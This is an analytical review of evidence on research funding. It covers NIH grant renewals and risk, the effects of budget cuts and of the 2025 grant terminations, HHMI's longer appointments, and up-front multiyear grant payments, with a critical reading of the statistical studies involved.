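Renewed and unrenewed projects might differ from the start in how risky the research is. Scientists often complain that reviewers punish risk, so Azoulay and Greenblatt tested whether R01 grant terms with riskier research were less likely to lead to a renewal. They studied 103,164 funded terms between 1980 and 2015, held by 37,222 PIs. No single measure captures risk in science, so they used four, all based on papers that acknowledged the grant.

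- *Extreme tail outcomes* is the distance between the grant's most cited and least cited papers, in citation percentiles. A project with one hit and one flop scores high.
- *Disruption* depends on how later scientists cite a paper. If they cite it without citing the earlier work it built on, it has displaced that work and counts as disruptive. Each grant gets the score of its most disruptive paper.
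- *Pivoting* is the share of a grant's topic combinations that are new to the PI. Librarians tag each paper in PubMed with standard subject terms. A paper tagged "asthma", "mice" and "sleep" has three pairs of terms, and if the PI's papers from the previous five years contain only the pair asthma–mice, two-thirds of the pairs are new.
- *Standing out* uses the same pairs but compares them with other scientists' grants. It is the share that appears in no other funded proposal from the same review panel, institute and year.

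Azoulay and Greenblatt then compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth, adjusting for characteristics of the PI, the institution and the grant. The gaps below are from the paper's February 2025 version, and the renewal rates are calculated from those gaps and the percentage declines reported with them.

| Measure of risk | Renewal rate, safest tenth | Renewal rate, riskiest tenth | Gap |
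|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme tail outcomes | 46% | 37% | 9.5 points |
| Disruption | 45% | 34% | 11.1 points |
| Pivoting | 45% | 38% | 6.9 points |
| Standing out | 42% | 38% | 4.0 points |

By contrast, grants with more novel research were more likely to win renewal. Azoulay and Greenblatt take this as evidence that novelty and risk are different. An idea can be new and still easy to test, as when Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. If NIH prefers to renew novel projects, that preference may partly explain Li and Bai's finding that renewed PIs go on to publish more novel work.

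Azoulay and Greenblatt argue that NIH is too wary of risk, even given that some risky projects are not worth funding. The renewal gap between risky and safe projects was larger for new investigators and in novel areas, where reviewers know least about what a project could achieve and have the most to learn from trying it. Among renewed grants, the riskier ones went on to produce papers that were cited more often in patents. This would be expected if risky projects had to be better than safe ones to win renewal, though risky research might also lead to more patents for other reasons.

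In a later revision of the paper, Azoulay and Greenblatt define risk as a choice, made in advance, to work on something with a wider or less well understood range of possible results than the alternatives. A measure such as extreme tail outcomes captures that choice only indirectly, because it depends on how the papers turned out. In the revision, the main result still holds for all four measures. The gap is still larger for new investigators and "tends to be sharper" for more novel research.

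The word "penalty" implies that reviewers were responsible, but Azoulay and Greenblatt couldn't confirm this. They had no access to applications, so they couldn't separate PIs whom NIH rejected from PIs who never applied. This matters most for pivoting, because a PI who has moved into a new area may prefer to propose a new grant there and let the old project lapse, even though no reviewer objected to it. The risk measures also describe the term that has just ended, on the assumption that a PI who took risks then would take them again in the next one.

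The sample also leaves out grants that produced no papers, for which most measures of risk would be undefined. Those grants probably include many of the risky projects that failed outright and many of the clearest losses at renewal. Azoulay and Greenblatt consider their estimates a lower bound for a different reason, which is that every project in the data had already passed review once, and reviewers may have rejected the riskiest proposals at that stage.

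The losers were already doing somewhat different science from the winners, which complicates comparisons between them. If the losers continue in the same way, their later work will contain more hits and more flops than the winners' work, whatever happens to their funding. Losing a grant could then appear to improve people's research in a study that counts hits, and to harm it in a study that counts failed projects.

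The imbalance is modest, however. Of 100 grants from the riskiest tenth and 100 from the safest tenth, as measured by extreme tail outcomes, NIH renews 37 of the risky ones and 46 of the safe ones. Risky grants therefore make up 45% of those renewed and 54% of those not renewed. Researchers can correct for this difference because all four measures come from public data, but they cannot correct for doubts or hopes that were never recorded in a database.

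### What reviewers can see

A renewal application contains information missing from the PI's publication record, such as unpublished results and a plan for the next five years. Reviewers may notice that a project is about to succeed, or has stalled, well before its papers show it.

Suppose 100 investigators have identical records when their grants expire. Fifty have promising unpublished results and will publish 12 papers each over the next five years, with or without a renewal. The other 50 have run into trouble and will publish 8 each. Reviewers can usually tell from the applications which group an investigator is in.

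| | Promising | Stalled | Average papers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewed | 40 | 10 | 11.2 |
| Not renewed | 10 | 40 | 8.8 |

The renewed PIs publish 27% more than the others, although the money had no effect on anyone's output. Matching doesn't remove this bias, because all 100 PIs look the same on paper. Difference-in-differences doesn't remove it either, because the two groups had the same output until the grants expired and diverged only afterwards, so a check for parallel trends would not reveal the problem.

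In this example, matching exaggerates the harm of losing a grant, which is the more likely error if reviewers have any skill. Matching could instead understate the harm if many PIs let a grant lapse because they have found something better to do, such as a privately funded project. The unrenewed group would then include some people with unusually good prospects.

One remedy is to match researchers on reviewers' scores as well. *The Impact of Research Funding on Knowledge Creation and Dissemination* (2020) did this for Swiss National Science Foundation grants. After matching, the funded and unfunded researchers had similar evaluation scores and similar predicted chances of funding. The scores reflect much of what the reviewers noticed, so this comparison is more convincing than one based on public records alone.

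The more closely a funder follows its scores, the harder it is to find unfunded researchers who scored as well as funded ones, so those who exist must each serve as the match for many people. In the Swiss study, about a tenth of the unfunded researchers each served as a match around 200 times, so anything unusual about a few of them could greatly affect the result. The reason a well-scored application went unfunded may also predict what happened next.

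### A cutoff comparison for renewals

None of these studies compares renewal applications that scored just above the funding cutoff with those just below it. Haggerty and Fenton compared everyone who won again with everyone who did not. Li and Bai, like Azoulay and Greenblatt, had no data on rejected applications. Jacob and Lefgren's cutoff study at NIH pooled renewals with new applications, and the one by Wang and colleagues left renewals out.

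NIH has this information. Azoulay and Greenblatt note that the agency's employees can see unfunded applications and their average scores, but that outside researchers usually can't. Haggerty and Fenton, who used NIH's internal database, knew which applications were renewals and had percentile ranks for many of those that reviewers had discussed. A researcher with the same records could follow PIs whose renewals scored just above or just below the payline. Linking these records to the payroll and tax data that Tham and colleagues used would also show what happened to the PIs' staff.

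A study comparing PIs whose renewal applications scored just above and just below the payline would need a lot of applications. Even the National Cancer Institute, one of NIH's largest institutes, receives only about 440 renewal applications a year. If a tenth of them scored within five percentile points of the payline, ten years of applications would provide roughly 220 on each side. A difference of less than about nine percentage points in the share of PIs still doing research would then be hard to tell from chance. Resubmissions would make a difference even harder to detect, because many of the PIs who missed the payline would win on the next attempt. Researchers would therefore have to pool applications from several institutes. The applications would also have to date from before 2026, when NIH stopped using paylines.

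## Budget cuts and mass grant terminations

When NIH turns down one renewal, it spends the money on another project. The lab that lost its grant may shrink or close, but the total amount of funded research stays the same, and a nearby lab may be hiring. After a budget cut, no other project gets the money, and the labs that could have hired the displaced staff are short of funds too.

### Why wider cuts can do more harm

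Suppose a field has 20 labs with four staff each, and every funded lab has one vacancy a year. If one lab loses its only grant, four people need jobs and the other 19 labs have 19 vacancies. If eight labs lose their grants at once, 32 people compete for 12 vacancies, and at least 20 of them have to leave the field.

Mass terminations also make other kinds of help scarcer, because a university can cover salaries for one lab more easily than for a whole department, and collaborators may have lost their own grants. Michigan Public's *Researchers say the Trump administration is finding new ways to punish science* (2026) describes a Harvard scientist whose team is gone. He would like a younger computational biologist to take over the lab and continue the work, but Harvard has a hiring freeze and he doesn't expect that to happen soon.

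Comparing labs that lose grants with labs in the same field that keep them can understate this kind of harm, because the labs that keep their grants may also lose collaborators and stop hiring.

Budget cuts also affect researchers unevenly. About three-quarters of NIH's grant money is already promised to existing grants. Unless NIH trims those grants, a 5% cut to the total reduces the money for new awards and renewals by one-fifth, from 25% of the old total to 20%. The PIs whose grants expire that year bear most of the loss.

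A budget that stops growing can have a similar effect. Congress roughly doubled NIH's budget between fiscal 1998 and 2003, then let it grow more slowly than inflation. NIH still had to make yearly payments on grants awarded during the doubling, which left less for new awards. Universities had also hired more scientists, who sent in more applications. NIH funded about 30% of applications for research project grants in 2003 and about 20% in 2006. A PI who won a first R01 near the end of the doubling therefore faced much harder competition at renewal, even if the project had gone well.

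### Sudden cuts to federal programmes

In *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (2023), Babina, He and colleagues studied what happens when federal funding for a narrow field suddenly drops. They used records of everyone paid from research grants at 22 universities between 2001 and 2017, linked to tax records, patents and biomedical papers. They defined a field by the federal programme that funded it, such as the one for cardiovascular disease research.

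The economists counted a programme as cut if its funding fell by at least 40% in one year, after two fairly steady years, and later returned to its old level. They required a recovery to exclude fields that had run out of good ideas, which might lose their funding permanently and whose output would fall anyway. Sixty-one programmes qualified. The economists used difference-in-differences to compare about 1,300 researchers who depended on these programmes with 16,700 whose programmes had no such cut.

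The typical programme lost about half its funding and recovered within three years, but researchers' own federal spending fell by 28% and stayed low for longer. Federal money made up about 80% of research funding in the data, so total funding would have fallen by about 22% if nothing had replaced the lost money. It fell by 14%, which suggests that other sources made up roughly a third of the loss.

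| Per researcher per year | Average | Change after a cut | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publications | 0.30 | −0.05 | −0.08 to −0.01 |
| Chance of working at a new high-tech firm | 0.23% | −0.18 points | −0.33 to −0.03 points |
| Chance of a patent | 0.23% | +0.26 points | +0.06 to +0.46 points |

The intervals here are calculated from the reported standard errors. They are probably too narrow because each researcher is counted as separate evidence, even though the cuts hit whole programmes.

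Publications fell by about 15%. The drop came from faculty, who published 18% fewer papers, and it was largest for basic research and highly cited work. It is more than twice the 6% drop that Jacob and Lefgren found after the loss of an entire R01, even though the researchers in this study lost only part of their federal money. The difference is consistent with the idea that wider cuts do more harm, but the ranges of the two estimates overlap, and the studies cover different fields and years.

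The estimated fall in start-ups, about 80%, rests on very few firms. At the average rate, about three in 1,300 researchers would move to a new high-tech firm each year, and the estimate implies a drop to fewer than one. Patents roughly doubled, also from a low base, and the additional ones tended to receive few citations. Babina and colleagues think the shift towards private money explains much of this. Federal agencies usually let researchers publish and use their results freely, while companies that sponsor research often want the rights to it.

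Researchers in the affected fields also became about 15 percentage points less likely to work at a university, from a base of 50%. In the study of late renewals by Cheng and colleagues, the difference was 5 points in the first two years. The samples differ, but people who leave a lab when its whole field is short of money probably have fewer academic jobs to go to.

The cut affected only researchers who had not recently won an award. Researchers with years left on a grant could wait for the programme to recover. The loss of publications among the people most exposed, including PIs whose renewals came up in a bad year, was therefore greater than the 15% average.

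Unlike these programmes, US military funding for university research did not recover after falling by nearly two-thirds between 1970 and the mid-1970s. Gross, Sampat and Zhang (2026) found in *Retreating from Science* that the number of university scientists, the number of new PhDs and research output all declined afterwards. Early-career scientists who had military funding in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many moved to industry. Some of them patented more, but science-based innovation in the affected technologies appears to have fallen overall.

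### Emergency grants after the Soviet collapse

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, science there lost nearly all its public funding. Many scientists went unpaid for long periods. Between 1991 and 1993, the number of researchers in Russia fell by 31% in industrial science and 35% in higher education, but by only 6.5% at the Academy of Sciences, which did most of the basic research.

In *Saving Soviet Science*, Ganguli (2011) studied whether small emergency grants kept scientists working. In 1993 a foundation set up by the financier George Soros gave more than 26,000 scientists $500 each, about a year's salary. Applicants needed three papers in qualifying journals since 1988 and had to meet a few other conditions, such as having a low income. No panel judged their proposals.

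The rule set a cutoff at the start of 1988. A physicist with two papers in 1992 could get the money if a third was published in 1988, but not if it was published in 1987. Ganguli compared scientists whose first of three papers came out just before the cutoff with those whose first came out just after it.

Without a grant, scientists near the cutoff published about 3.5 papers between 1994 and 2002. The grant added an estimated 4.8 papers and raised the share still publishing in 1998–2002 by 40 percentage points, from a base of 50%. By Ganguli's rough calculation, the foundation spent about $100 for each extra paper, or one-fifth of a scientist's annual salary.

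These estimates are less exact than they look. Only about a quarter of the scientists who just qualified received the money, and some below the cutoff appear in the data as recipients. Crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a grant by only 15 percentage points, so the calculation magnifies any random difference between the groups nearly sevenfold. A simpler comparison avoids this problem by ignoring who received the grant. In that comparison, scientists who just qualified published 20% more per year than those who just missed. Ganguli also tested two false cutoffs, where no effect should appear, and found none. The published version, Ganguli (2017), has the same main conclusions.

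The grant had a large effect on whether scientists stayed in science outside Moscow, but no effect in Moscow, where they had more chance of other funding and other careers. This difference supports the argument about replacement money, but $500 also bought less in Moscow, which may explain part of the difference.

Junior staff benefited for a shorter time. The foundation gave a further $1,000 to the teams of about 2,000 leading scientists, and Ganguli followed 456 people who had probably worked with these leaders or with similar scientists who missed out. Those linked to a winning leader were 12 percentage points more likely to publish between 1994 and 1997, but the difference had disappeared by 1998–2002. One payment may only delay departures from a field that remains poorly funded.

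### The 2025 terminations

*The ship is going down and we are powerless* (Mastej, Do and Salles, 2025) reports that US agencies rarely terminated grants before 2025, and that when they did, it was almost always for misconduct. PIs had little reason to plan for a termination. Between 28 February and 22 August 2025, NIH terminated 2,291 active grants and withdrew $2.45 billion, according to *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups* (Oliveira, Huang and colleagues, 2026). NIH froze another 1,534 grants.

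NIH terminated most of these grants because of their subject or their university, not because of poor results. It targeted work on diversity and equity, and it cut off grants at particular universities with the stated aim of combating antisemitism. Harvard and the University of California system together held 1,122 of the terminated grants, almost half. One programme that had helped 18 institutions hire early-career faculty lost all its awards, regardless of what the new faculty were researching (Lockridge, Martell and colleagues, 2026, *Impacts on faculty following political shifts and grant terminations*).

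Oliveira and colleagues conclude that the terminations hit early-career researchers and women disproportionately. Their own figures provide limited support for the first claim.

| Grant holder | Terminated grants | Money withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Professor | 1,044 | $1,720 million |
| Associate professor | 366 | $299 million |
| Assistant professor | 251 | $94 million |
| Postdoc | 100 | $7 million |
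| Doctoral student | 279 | $6 million |
| Other | 251 | $333 million |

The dollar amounts are calculated from each group's total awards and the percentage cancelled. Full professors held 46% of the grants and lost 70% of the money. To show that junior researchers lost more than their share, the study would have needed to compare them with everyone else NIH was funding.

The preprint *Effect of the 2025 National Institutes of Health grants disruption* covers 80,976 active projects, of which 4,961 were terminated, frozen or otherwise disrupted. After adjustment for grant type, grant age and institution, principal investigators (PIs) with no earlier NIH grant were 77% more likely to have their project disrupted than those who had one. In a stricter check that measured every PI's experience in the same year, the figure fell to 22%, with a range from 5% less likely to 58% more likely. Most of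 the disrupted grants belonged to PIs who had won NIH money before, since first-time PIs held only 237 of them.

These counts exclude staff paid from the grants. Postdocs and students working on a professor's R01 could lose their jobs without appearing in the data, so the burden on junior researchers was larger than the table shows.

The evidence on women is mixed. They led 42% of the terminated R01s, compared with about a third of all R01s and similar grants in an earlier count cited by Lockridge and colleagues. Oliveira and colleagues claim that women had more unspent money when their grants ended, but this seems to be a mistake. Their text gives the unspent share as 57.9% for women and 48.2% for men, but these appear to be the shares already spent, because the paper's tables show that NIH cancelled 42.1% of women's funding and 51.8% of men's.

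### Stopping an experiment halfway

A principal investigator whose renewal fails has known the grant's end date for years and has had time to finish experiments, avoid starting new ones and warn postdocs to look for work. Termination removes that time, and the terminated grants still had, on average, 48% of their money left.

A study stopped halfway can be worth much less than half of a finished one. If a trial is designed to compare patients' health after four years and the funder stops it after two, the funder has spent half the money and has none of the main results. But by Oliveira and colleagues' count, the terminated grants had already produced more than 14,000 papers, so their suggestion that the money already spent was probably wasted goes too far.

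Some losses remain even if the money returns. Rebecca Fielding-Miller and colleagues, who surveyed PIs with terminated grants, warn that a temporary stop-work order can undo years of building trust with the communities taking part in a study (reported in CIDRAP News, *NIH grant terminations had outsized effect on minority researchers, data suggest*, 2026). A lab that has lost its animals, samples or trained staff may also have to start again.

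After a renewal narrowly fails, a PI can answer the reviewers' criticisms and resubmit. If a grant was terminated because NIH stopped funding the subject, a better application will not help, and the PI has to change topic or find another funder. But the terminated project had already passed review, which may help persuade a foundation to support it. A court can also restore a terminated grant, whereas a PI who loses a renewal normally has to compete again.

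### How much money came back

In June 2025, a federal judge ruled that some of the terminations were discriminatory, and NIH reinstated some of the grants. Researchers therefore probably lost less than the $2.45 billion that NIH first withdrew.

Reinstated grants are hard to count because a court order does not show that payments have resumed. Grant Witness, an independent project that tracks the terminations, labels grants under such an order "possibly reinstated" until it can confirm the funding, according to *Patterns and implications of 2025 NIH-F31 grant terminations*.

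In a survey by the news outlet STAT, 35% of researchers whose funding had been cut or delayed said all of it had returned, 26% said some had and 27% said none had, according to Healthcare Brew's *A year into funding cuts, where do NIH researchers stand?* (2026). These percentages count researchers rather than grants, and they include people whose payments were only late. They suggest that reinstatement was common but often incomplete.

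### What researchers say happened to their labs

Nearly 1,000 NIH-funded researchers answered the STAT survey. More than a quarter had laid off lab members and more than two in five had cancelled planned research. Some expected their labs to close permanently. ITIF, a US think tank, notes that 13% said their labs had lost researchers to other countries.

In a *Boston Globe* survey of NIH grantees in Massachusetts, one-third of respondents had laid off workers, most had delayed hiring and more than one in six had lost researchers to institutions abroad, according to Chemistry World's *US researchers are advising students not to enter academia*. But only about 370 of nearly 4,000 scientists (about 9%) responded, according to MassINC Polling Group's *MPG partners with The Boston Globe to survey NIH grantees in Massachusetts*.

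With so few responses, the results could be far from representative. If one-third of the 370 respondents laid off staff and nobody else did, the share among everyone surveyed would be only 3%, compared with 33% if nonrespondents were just like respondents. People who have been hurt have more reason to reply, so the true share is probably below a third. The bias could also run the other way, since a scientist who has closed a lab and moved abroad may no longer read email at the old address.

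Shalev, Nowels and colleagues (2026) got a higher response rate for *Federal Policy Changes and Career Stability Among NIH K-Award Recipients*. Between April and June 2025, they emailed 6,118 holders of K awards, which support scientists who are becoming independent. Excluding undeliverable emails, 34% responded. The respondents' awards and backgrounds resembled those of K-award holders in general, though women were somewhat overrepresented.

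Of the 1,904 respondents, 18% reported significant funding disruptions and 24% minor ones. However, 70% felt less likely to continue doing research than a year earlier, including 18% who felt much less likely. Many people who were still receiving funding had therefore become less sure of their careers. A field-wide shock also differs from one lab's loss in this respect, because researchers who still have funding can see that they might lose it too.

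If nobody who ignored the survey felt much less likely to continue, the people who do would make up about 6% of those contacted. The odds of reporting this were about two and a half times as high for postdocs as for associate professors, after adjusting for age, field and type of award. These answers describe intentions rather than actual departures.

Fielding-Miller's team had the highest response rate, with answers from 941 (49%) of 1,918 PIs whose grants NIH had terminated. Their survey focused on who had been affected, and found that nearly half of the PIs who lost grants for equity-related reasons were Black, Indigenous or other people of colour. Even with this response rate, the PIs who didn't answer could change that result, because researchers from the targeted groups may have been especially keen or especially afraid to respond.

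### Late payments in 2026

By 2026, delays had become a larger part of the problem. Congress had restored much of the money the administration tried to cut, but advocates for scientists complained that it was slow to reach labs. Kim (2026), in *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show*, reports that experts think NIH's steady total budget hides deeper disruptions.

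In fiscal 2023, 912 projects waited more than 60 days for a yearly instalment of an existing grant. Scott and Ross counted 2.9 times as many in fiscal 2025, and by 23 June 2026, fiscal 2026 was on course for 3.2 times the 2023 number. On that date, 407 projects were still waiting. Twenty-four of them had already been terminated and reinstated, or affected by a freeze at their university.

The delays varied widely between NIH institutes. Before 2025, a typical institute paid 2% of its instalments this late, and the worst paid 6%. In the first part of fiscal 2026, the share reached 23% at the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute and 42% at the Fogarty International Center, which supports global health research. Scott and Ross found no clear pattern in which projects were affected, and suggest additional political review and NIH's staff losses as likely causes.

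If the delays are unrelated to the projects, they could help show whether late funding itself makes staff leave. A late instalment involves no new competition, so a weak project would be a less likely explanation for departures after one than for departures after a late competitive renewal.

### Measured effects and projections

The numbers of terminated grants and overdue payments are direct measurements, the layoffs are reports from PIs, and some of the most quoted losses are projections. Oliveira and colleagues estimated the lost economic output at about $6.3 billion by multiplying the withdrawn $2.45 billion by 2.56, an estimate of the economic activity that each NIH dollar generates. They describe the result as a benchmark, not a verified outcome. It also leaves out what NIH funded instead. NIH still used its whole grants budget in fiscal 2025, so other labs may have gained part of what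 these projects lost.

Any effect on publications will probably take longer to appear than the departures. Babina and colleagues found that publications began to fall only in the second or third year after a cut. For grants that NIH terminated in spring 2025, a similar delay would mean a decline starting in 2027 or 2028. A steady number of papers before then would be little evidence of how much harm the terminations had done.

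## Evidence on longer grants and bridge funding

Labs lose staff when a renewal comes late and publish less after a deep cut, but this does not show that longer grants would produce better research. A gap interrupts work that a lab has already planned, while a longer grant may change what the lab plans and uses money that could have gone to someone else.

Funders have rarely tried longer grants, which makes their effects hard to study. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, examined about 222,000 grants to large US universities and found that very few lasted more than six years. The best-known evidence comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder that supports scientists on unusually forgiving terms.

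### Howard Hughes investigators

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared HHMI's investigators with similar scientists who relied mainly on NIH.

| | NIH R01 at the time | HHMI appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Usually 3–5 years | 5 years for most, 3 or 7 for some |
| First review | Like any other | Lenient |
| If the funder doesn't renew | Money stops | Two more years of funding while it winds down |
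| What the money is for | One project | Whatever the investigator chooses to study |
| Feedback | Written critique of the application | Panel of leading scientists, yearly meetings |

Most HHMI appointments were no longer than a five-year R01. The larger difference was that HHMI tolerated early failure. It ended 15.5% of appointments at the first review, and an investigator's publications had no measurable effect on that decision. At the second review, it ended 28% of the remaining appointments, and publications mattered a great deal. By then, about 28 of 71 investigators (39%) had lost their appointments.

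The study followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. They already had an average of 8.5 papers among the most cited 1% in their field, compared with 3.7 for the comparison group of 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes. Azoulay and colleagues therefore gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the HHMI investigators in, for example, highly cited papers and NIH funding. They dropped four investigators who had no comparable prize winner and 45 prize winners who had little chance of being appointed. They then compared how much each group's output changed.

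| Papers per scientist | Weighted estimate | 95% interval | Without weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | +39% | 13% to 73% | +19% |
| Most cited 5% | +55% | 13% to 113% | +34% |
| Most cited 1% | +97% | 23% to 215% | +44% |

The intervals here are calculated from the reported standard errors. Every estimate shows a larger gain for highly cited papers than for papers in general, but the size of that gain is very uncertain. Nintil, a research blog, calls the effect "perhaps too good to be true".

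The two groups published at about the same rate for three years after the appointments, and the HHMI investigators pulled ahead only after four or five. One would expect this delay if they had started new lines of research. A funder judging them on their first few years would have seen no benefit.

Azoulay and colleagues also report that HHMI investigators published 35% more "flops", papers that ranked lower in citations than anything they had published before. Azoulay and colleagues take this as a sign of riskier research, but the investigators also published 25% to 39% more papers overall in the weighted estimates, so flops made up a similar share of their work. The investigators' papers also covered newer topics and overlapped less with their own earlier research, which is better evidence of exploration.

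### What caused the difference?

HHMI's selection panel read each nominee's plans closely, so it may have recognised scientists who were about to do exceptional work. Weighting by past publications cannot correct for that. HHMI also provided generous budgets, and Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that its investigators did not publish more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists.

The prestige of an HHMI appointment could also have raised citations, but that alone is unlikely to explain the results. Azoulay and colleagues cite a related study in which papers written before an appointment gained only a few extra citations afterwards. But prestige may also have attracted talented students and postdocs. The 73 HHMI labs trained 83 future winners of the early-career prizes, almost as many as the 90 trained by the 393 labs in the comparison group.

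The economists conclude that HHMI's incentives probably account for the difference. Even if they are right, the study cannot show which incentive mattered, because every HHMI investigator received the whole package. Grant length is one of the weaker candidates because it differed so little between the groups. A funder that doubled the length of its grants but kept strict project plans and a harsh first review would be testing a different set of incentives from HHMI's.

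The results may not apply to ordinary applicants either. HHMI chose from a small elite, and its detailed reviews took up a lot of leading scientists' time. Azoulay and colleagues doubt that a much larger programme could give equally good feedback.

### Why tolerating failure might help

In 1980, NIH reviewers advised the geneticist Mario Capecchi to drop one of the three projects in his application because they thought it would almost certainly fail. Many scientists in his position would have taken that advice, but Capecchi put nearly all his effort into that project. It succeeded within four years, NIH renewed his grant, and he later shared a Nobel Prize for the work. Capecchi said that without strong results in time, his NIH funding would have ended abruptly.

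Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, models this choice over two periods. A worker can use a familiar method with a known chance of success, *p*, or try a new one with a lower expected chance, *q*. If the new method works the first time, the worker learns that it is better than it looked, and its expected chance of success rises to *r*, which is higher than *p*. If it fails, the worker goes back to the familiar method. Trying the new method gives more successes overall when:

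q ≥ p ÷ (1 + r − p)

Suppose the familiar method works half the time, and a new method has a 36% chance of always working and a 64% chance of never working. Then *p* is 0.5 and *r* is 1, so the new method is worth trying if *q* is at least 0.33. The table shows the results for 100 scientists over two grant terms.

| Successful projects | Familiar method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| First term | 50 | 36 |
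| Second term, if everyone keeps their funding | 50 | 68 |
| Total | 100 | 104 |
| Second term, if only successful scientists are renewed | 25 | 36 |
| Total | 75 | 72 |

The new method is the better choice when everyone keeps their funding, but the familiar method is better when failure in the first term ends the grant, because the 64 scientists whose new method fails never get to use what they learned.

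The worker in Manso's model can also do nothing, so the funder has to reward success in the second period as well as protect the worker from failure. A scientist who fails early and succeeds later should earn more than one who does the reverse. The funder also has to commit to these terms in advance. Manso proves that a series of short contracts cannot reproduce the best long contract for exploration, although short contracts work just as well for familiar tasks.

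The model does not imply that funders should never end a grant. The threat of losing money discourages idleness as well as risk-taking, so it can help or hinder exploration depending on whether idleness or caution is the bigger problem. Manso's worker also cares only about pay and effort, whereas many scientists would explore out of curiosity.

Ederer and Manso (2011), in *Is Pay-for-Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested the theory in a laboratory experiment where participants looked for the best way to run a lemonade stand. According to InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation*, 80% of participants finished with the best location under a contract that rewarded later success without penalizing early failure, compared with 60% under a fixed wage and 40% under ordinary performance pay. The experiment isolates the effect of the contract, which the HHMI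 study could not do, but running a lemonade stand is very different from doing biology research.

### Would scientists rather have money or time?

Myers and Tham asked 4,175 US professors to imagine winning a grant of between $100,000 and $2 million that lasted from 2 to 10 years, with the amount and length chosen at random. Each professor picked the two most important changes the grant would allow from a list of five that included taking on riskier projects and working faster.

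Doubling the length of the grant made professors about 4 percentage points less likely to choose to work faster. It had no clear effect on risk-taking overall, but the effect was about 7 points larger for tenured professors than for untenured ones. This is roughly what Manso's theory predicts. *Incentives for Innovation* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2008), a summary of that work, gives tenure as an example of protection from failure. A longer grant may do little for a junior scientist who still has to impress a tenure committee in three years.

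In a second exercise, professors saw two grants, one several years longer than the other, and named the amount that would make the longer one equally attractive. They would give up about $57,000, or 7% of an average grant, for each extra year. Without the tenth of respondents most willing to trade money for time, the figure fell to $34,000.

The extra year in this exercise came with no extra money. In practice, grants that last a year longer are also about $500,000 larger on average, so scientists who praise long grants may partly be responding to their size. Only 3.3% of the professors contacted completed the survey, though their grants and publication records were similar to those of the professors who didn't.

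The survey also asked only professors. In the tax records Tham and colleagues studied, late renewals pushed trainees out of work but had almost no such effect on faculty. If professors bear little of the harm from unstable funding, their answers will understate what stability is worth to the whole lab.

NIH has offered a similar trade since 2015, when its institute for general medical sciences introduced the Maximizing Investigators' Research Award (MIRA). It supports a PI's whole research programme instead of a single project. Myers and Tham estimate that it gave researchers about 30% more time and 10–20% less money, a larger cut than the average professor in their survey would accept for the extra time. Some researchers welcomed the stability and freedom, while others feared the smaller budget would force them to lay people off.

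Myers and Tham could not formally evaluate MIRA because NIH introduced it in such a complex way. Their survey suggests that receiving a MIRA instead of an R01 would change the share of researchers choosing any given strategy by only about 1 percentage point. They think a grant's design matters more for who applies than for how the winners work. But the survey varied only the size and length of grants, so it provides little evidence about MIRA's other main feature, the freedom to change projects.

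### Fewer chances to win and to stop

Suppose a funder can support 160 labs at a time. It can make 40 four-year awards a year, or 20 eight-year awards of the same annual value. With the longer grants, each winner spends less time applying, but a scientist who is ready for a first grant has half as many awards to compete for each year, and a mistaken award lasts twice as long.

Renewal gives the funder a chance to correct such mistakes. Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser (2024) emphasise in *Designing Scientific Grants* that paying grants in stages effectively promotes productive use of the money. HHMI also used stages, but with a gentler first review. A review's value depends on how well reviewers can tell failed work from work that needs more time. NIH renews risky projects less often than safe ones, so its reviews may stop some promising research along with weak work.

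Freedom to change direction reduces the drawbacks of a long award. If a project fails in its second year, an HHMI investigator can move the money to something better, whereas a scientist with a long grant for one project may have to carry on with it.

### Paying for several years at once

In 2025, NIH began paying for more grants in full at the start instead of in yearly instalments. This makes a grant more secure for the lab that receives it but can leave less money for others. According to the Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration*, NIH said the change would free future budgets from commitments made in earlier years.

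The grants do not last any longer than before. Paying in advance protects a lab from a late or missing instalment, but Berg notes that labs used to receive nearly all their instalments anyway. The lab still has to win a renewal when the term ends, which is harder if NIH is making fewer awards.

The drop in awards is temporary if the budget stays the same, but it can last for years. Suppose the funder with 160 labs immediately switches all its new four-year grants to up-front payment. In the first year, three-quarters of its budget is already committed to older grants. The remaining quarter would have covered the first year of 40 new grants under the old system, but now it covers all four years of only 10.

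| Year | New grants | Labs with funding |
|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | 40 | 160 |
| 1 | 10 | 130 |
| 2 | 20 | 110 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | 100 |
| 5 | 40 | 130 |
| 6 | 40 | 150 |
| 7 | 40 | 160 |

The number of new grants recovers by the fourth year, but the number of funded labs doesn't recover until the seventh. PIs whose renewals come up in the first three years bear much of the loss, however good their work is.

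NIH has moved more gradually. AAMC's *Multiyear Funding of NIH Research Grants* (2026) reports that NIH put $2.2 billion into new and renewed research project grants paid up front in fiscal 2025, up from $960 million the year before. NIH's research spending fell by only 1% that year, but the agency made 5,564 (8.6%) fewer grants, according to Fierce Biotech's *Despite delays, NIH grants generated a 250% return on $36.6B investment*. The average grant grew by 9%. The number of researchers who won R01s fell from 7,720 to 5,885, according to AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025*.

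The year is a poor test of the policy because NIH had fallen far behind in making awards. AAMC explains that NIH used up-front payments to commit large sums quickly before the fiscal year ended. Without these payments, NIH might have made more awards or left some of the money unspent.

The policy made grants less predictable for scientists just outside the new funding range. Joshua Jacobs, a biomedical engineer at Columbia University, told The Transmitter (*NIH awarded 37 percent fewer neuroscience-related grants in 2025*) that one of his proposals had scored at the 7th percentile, and he thought NIH would surely have funded it in earlier years. He did not know whether to close his existing projects or write more applications.

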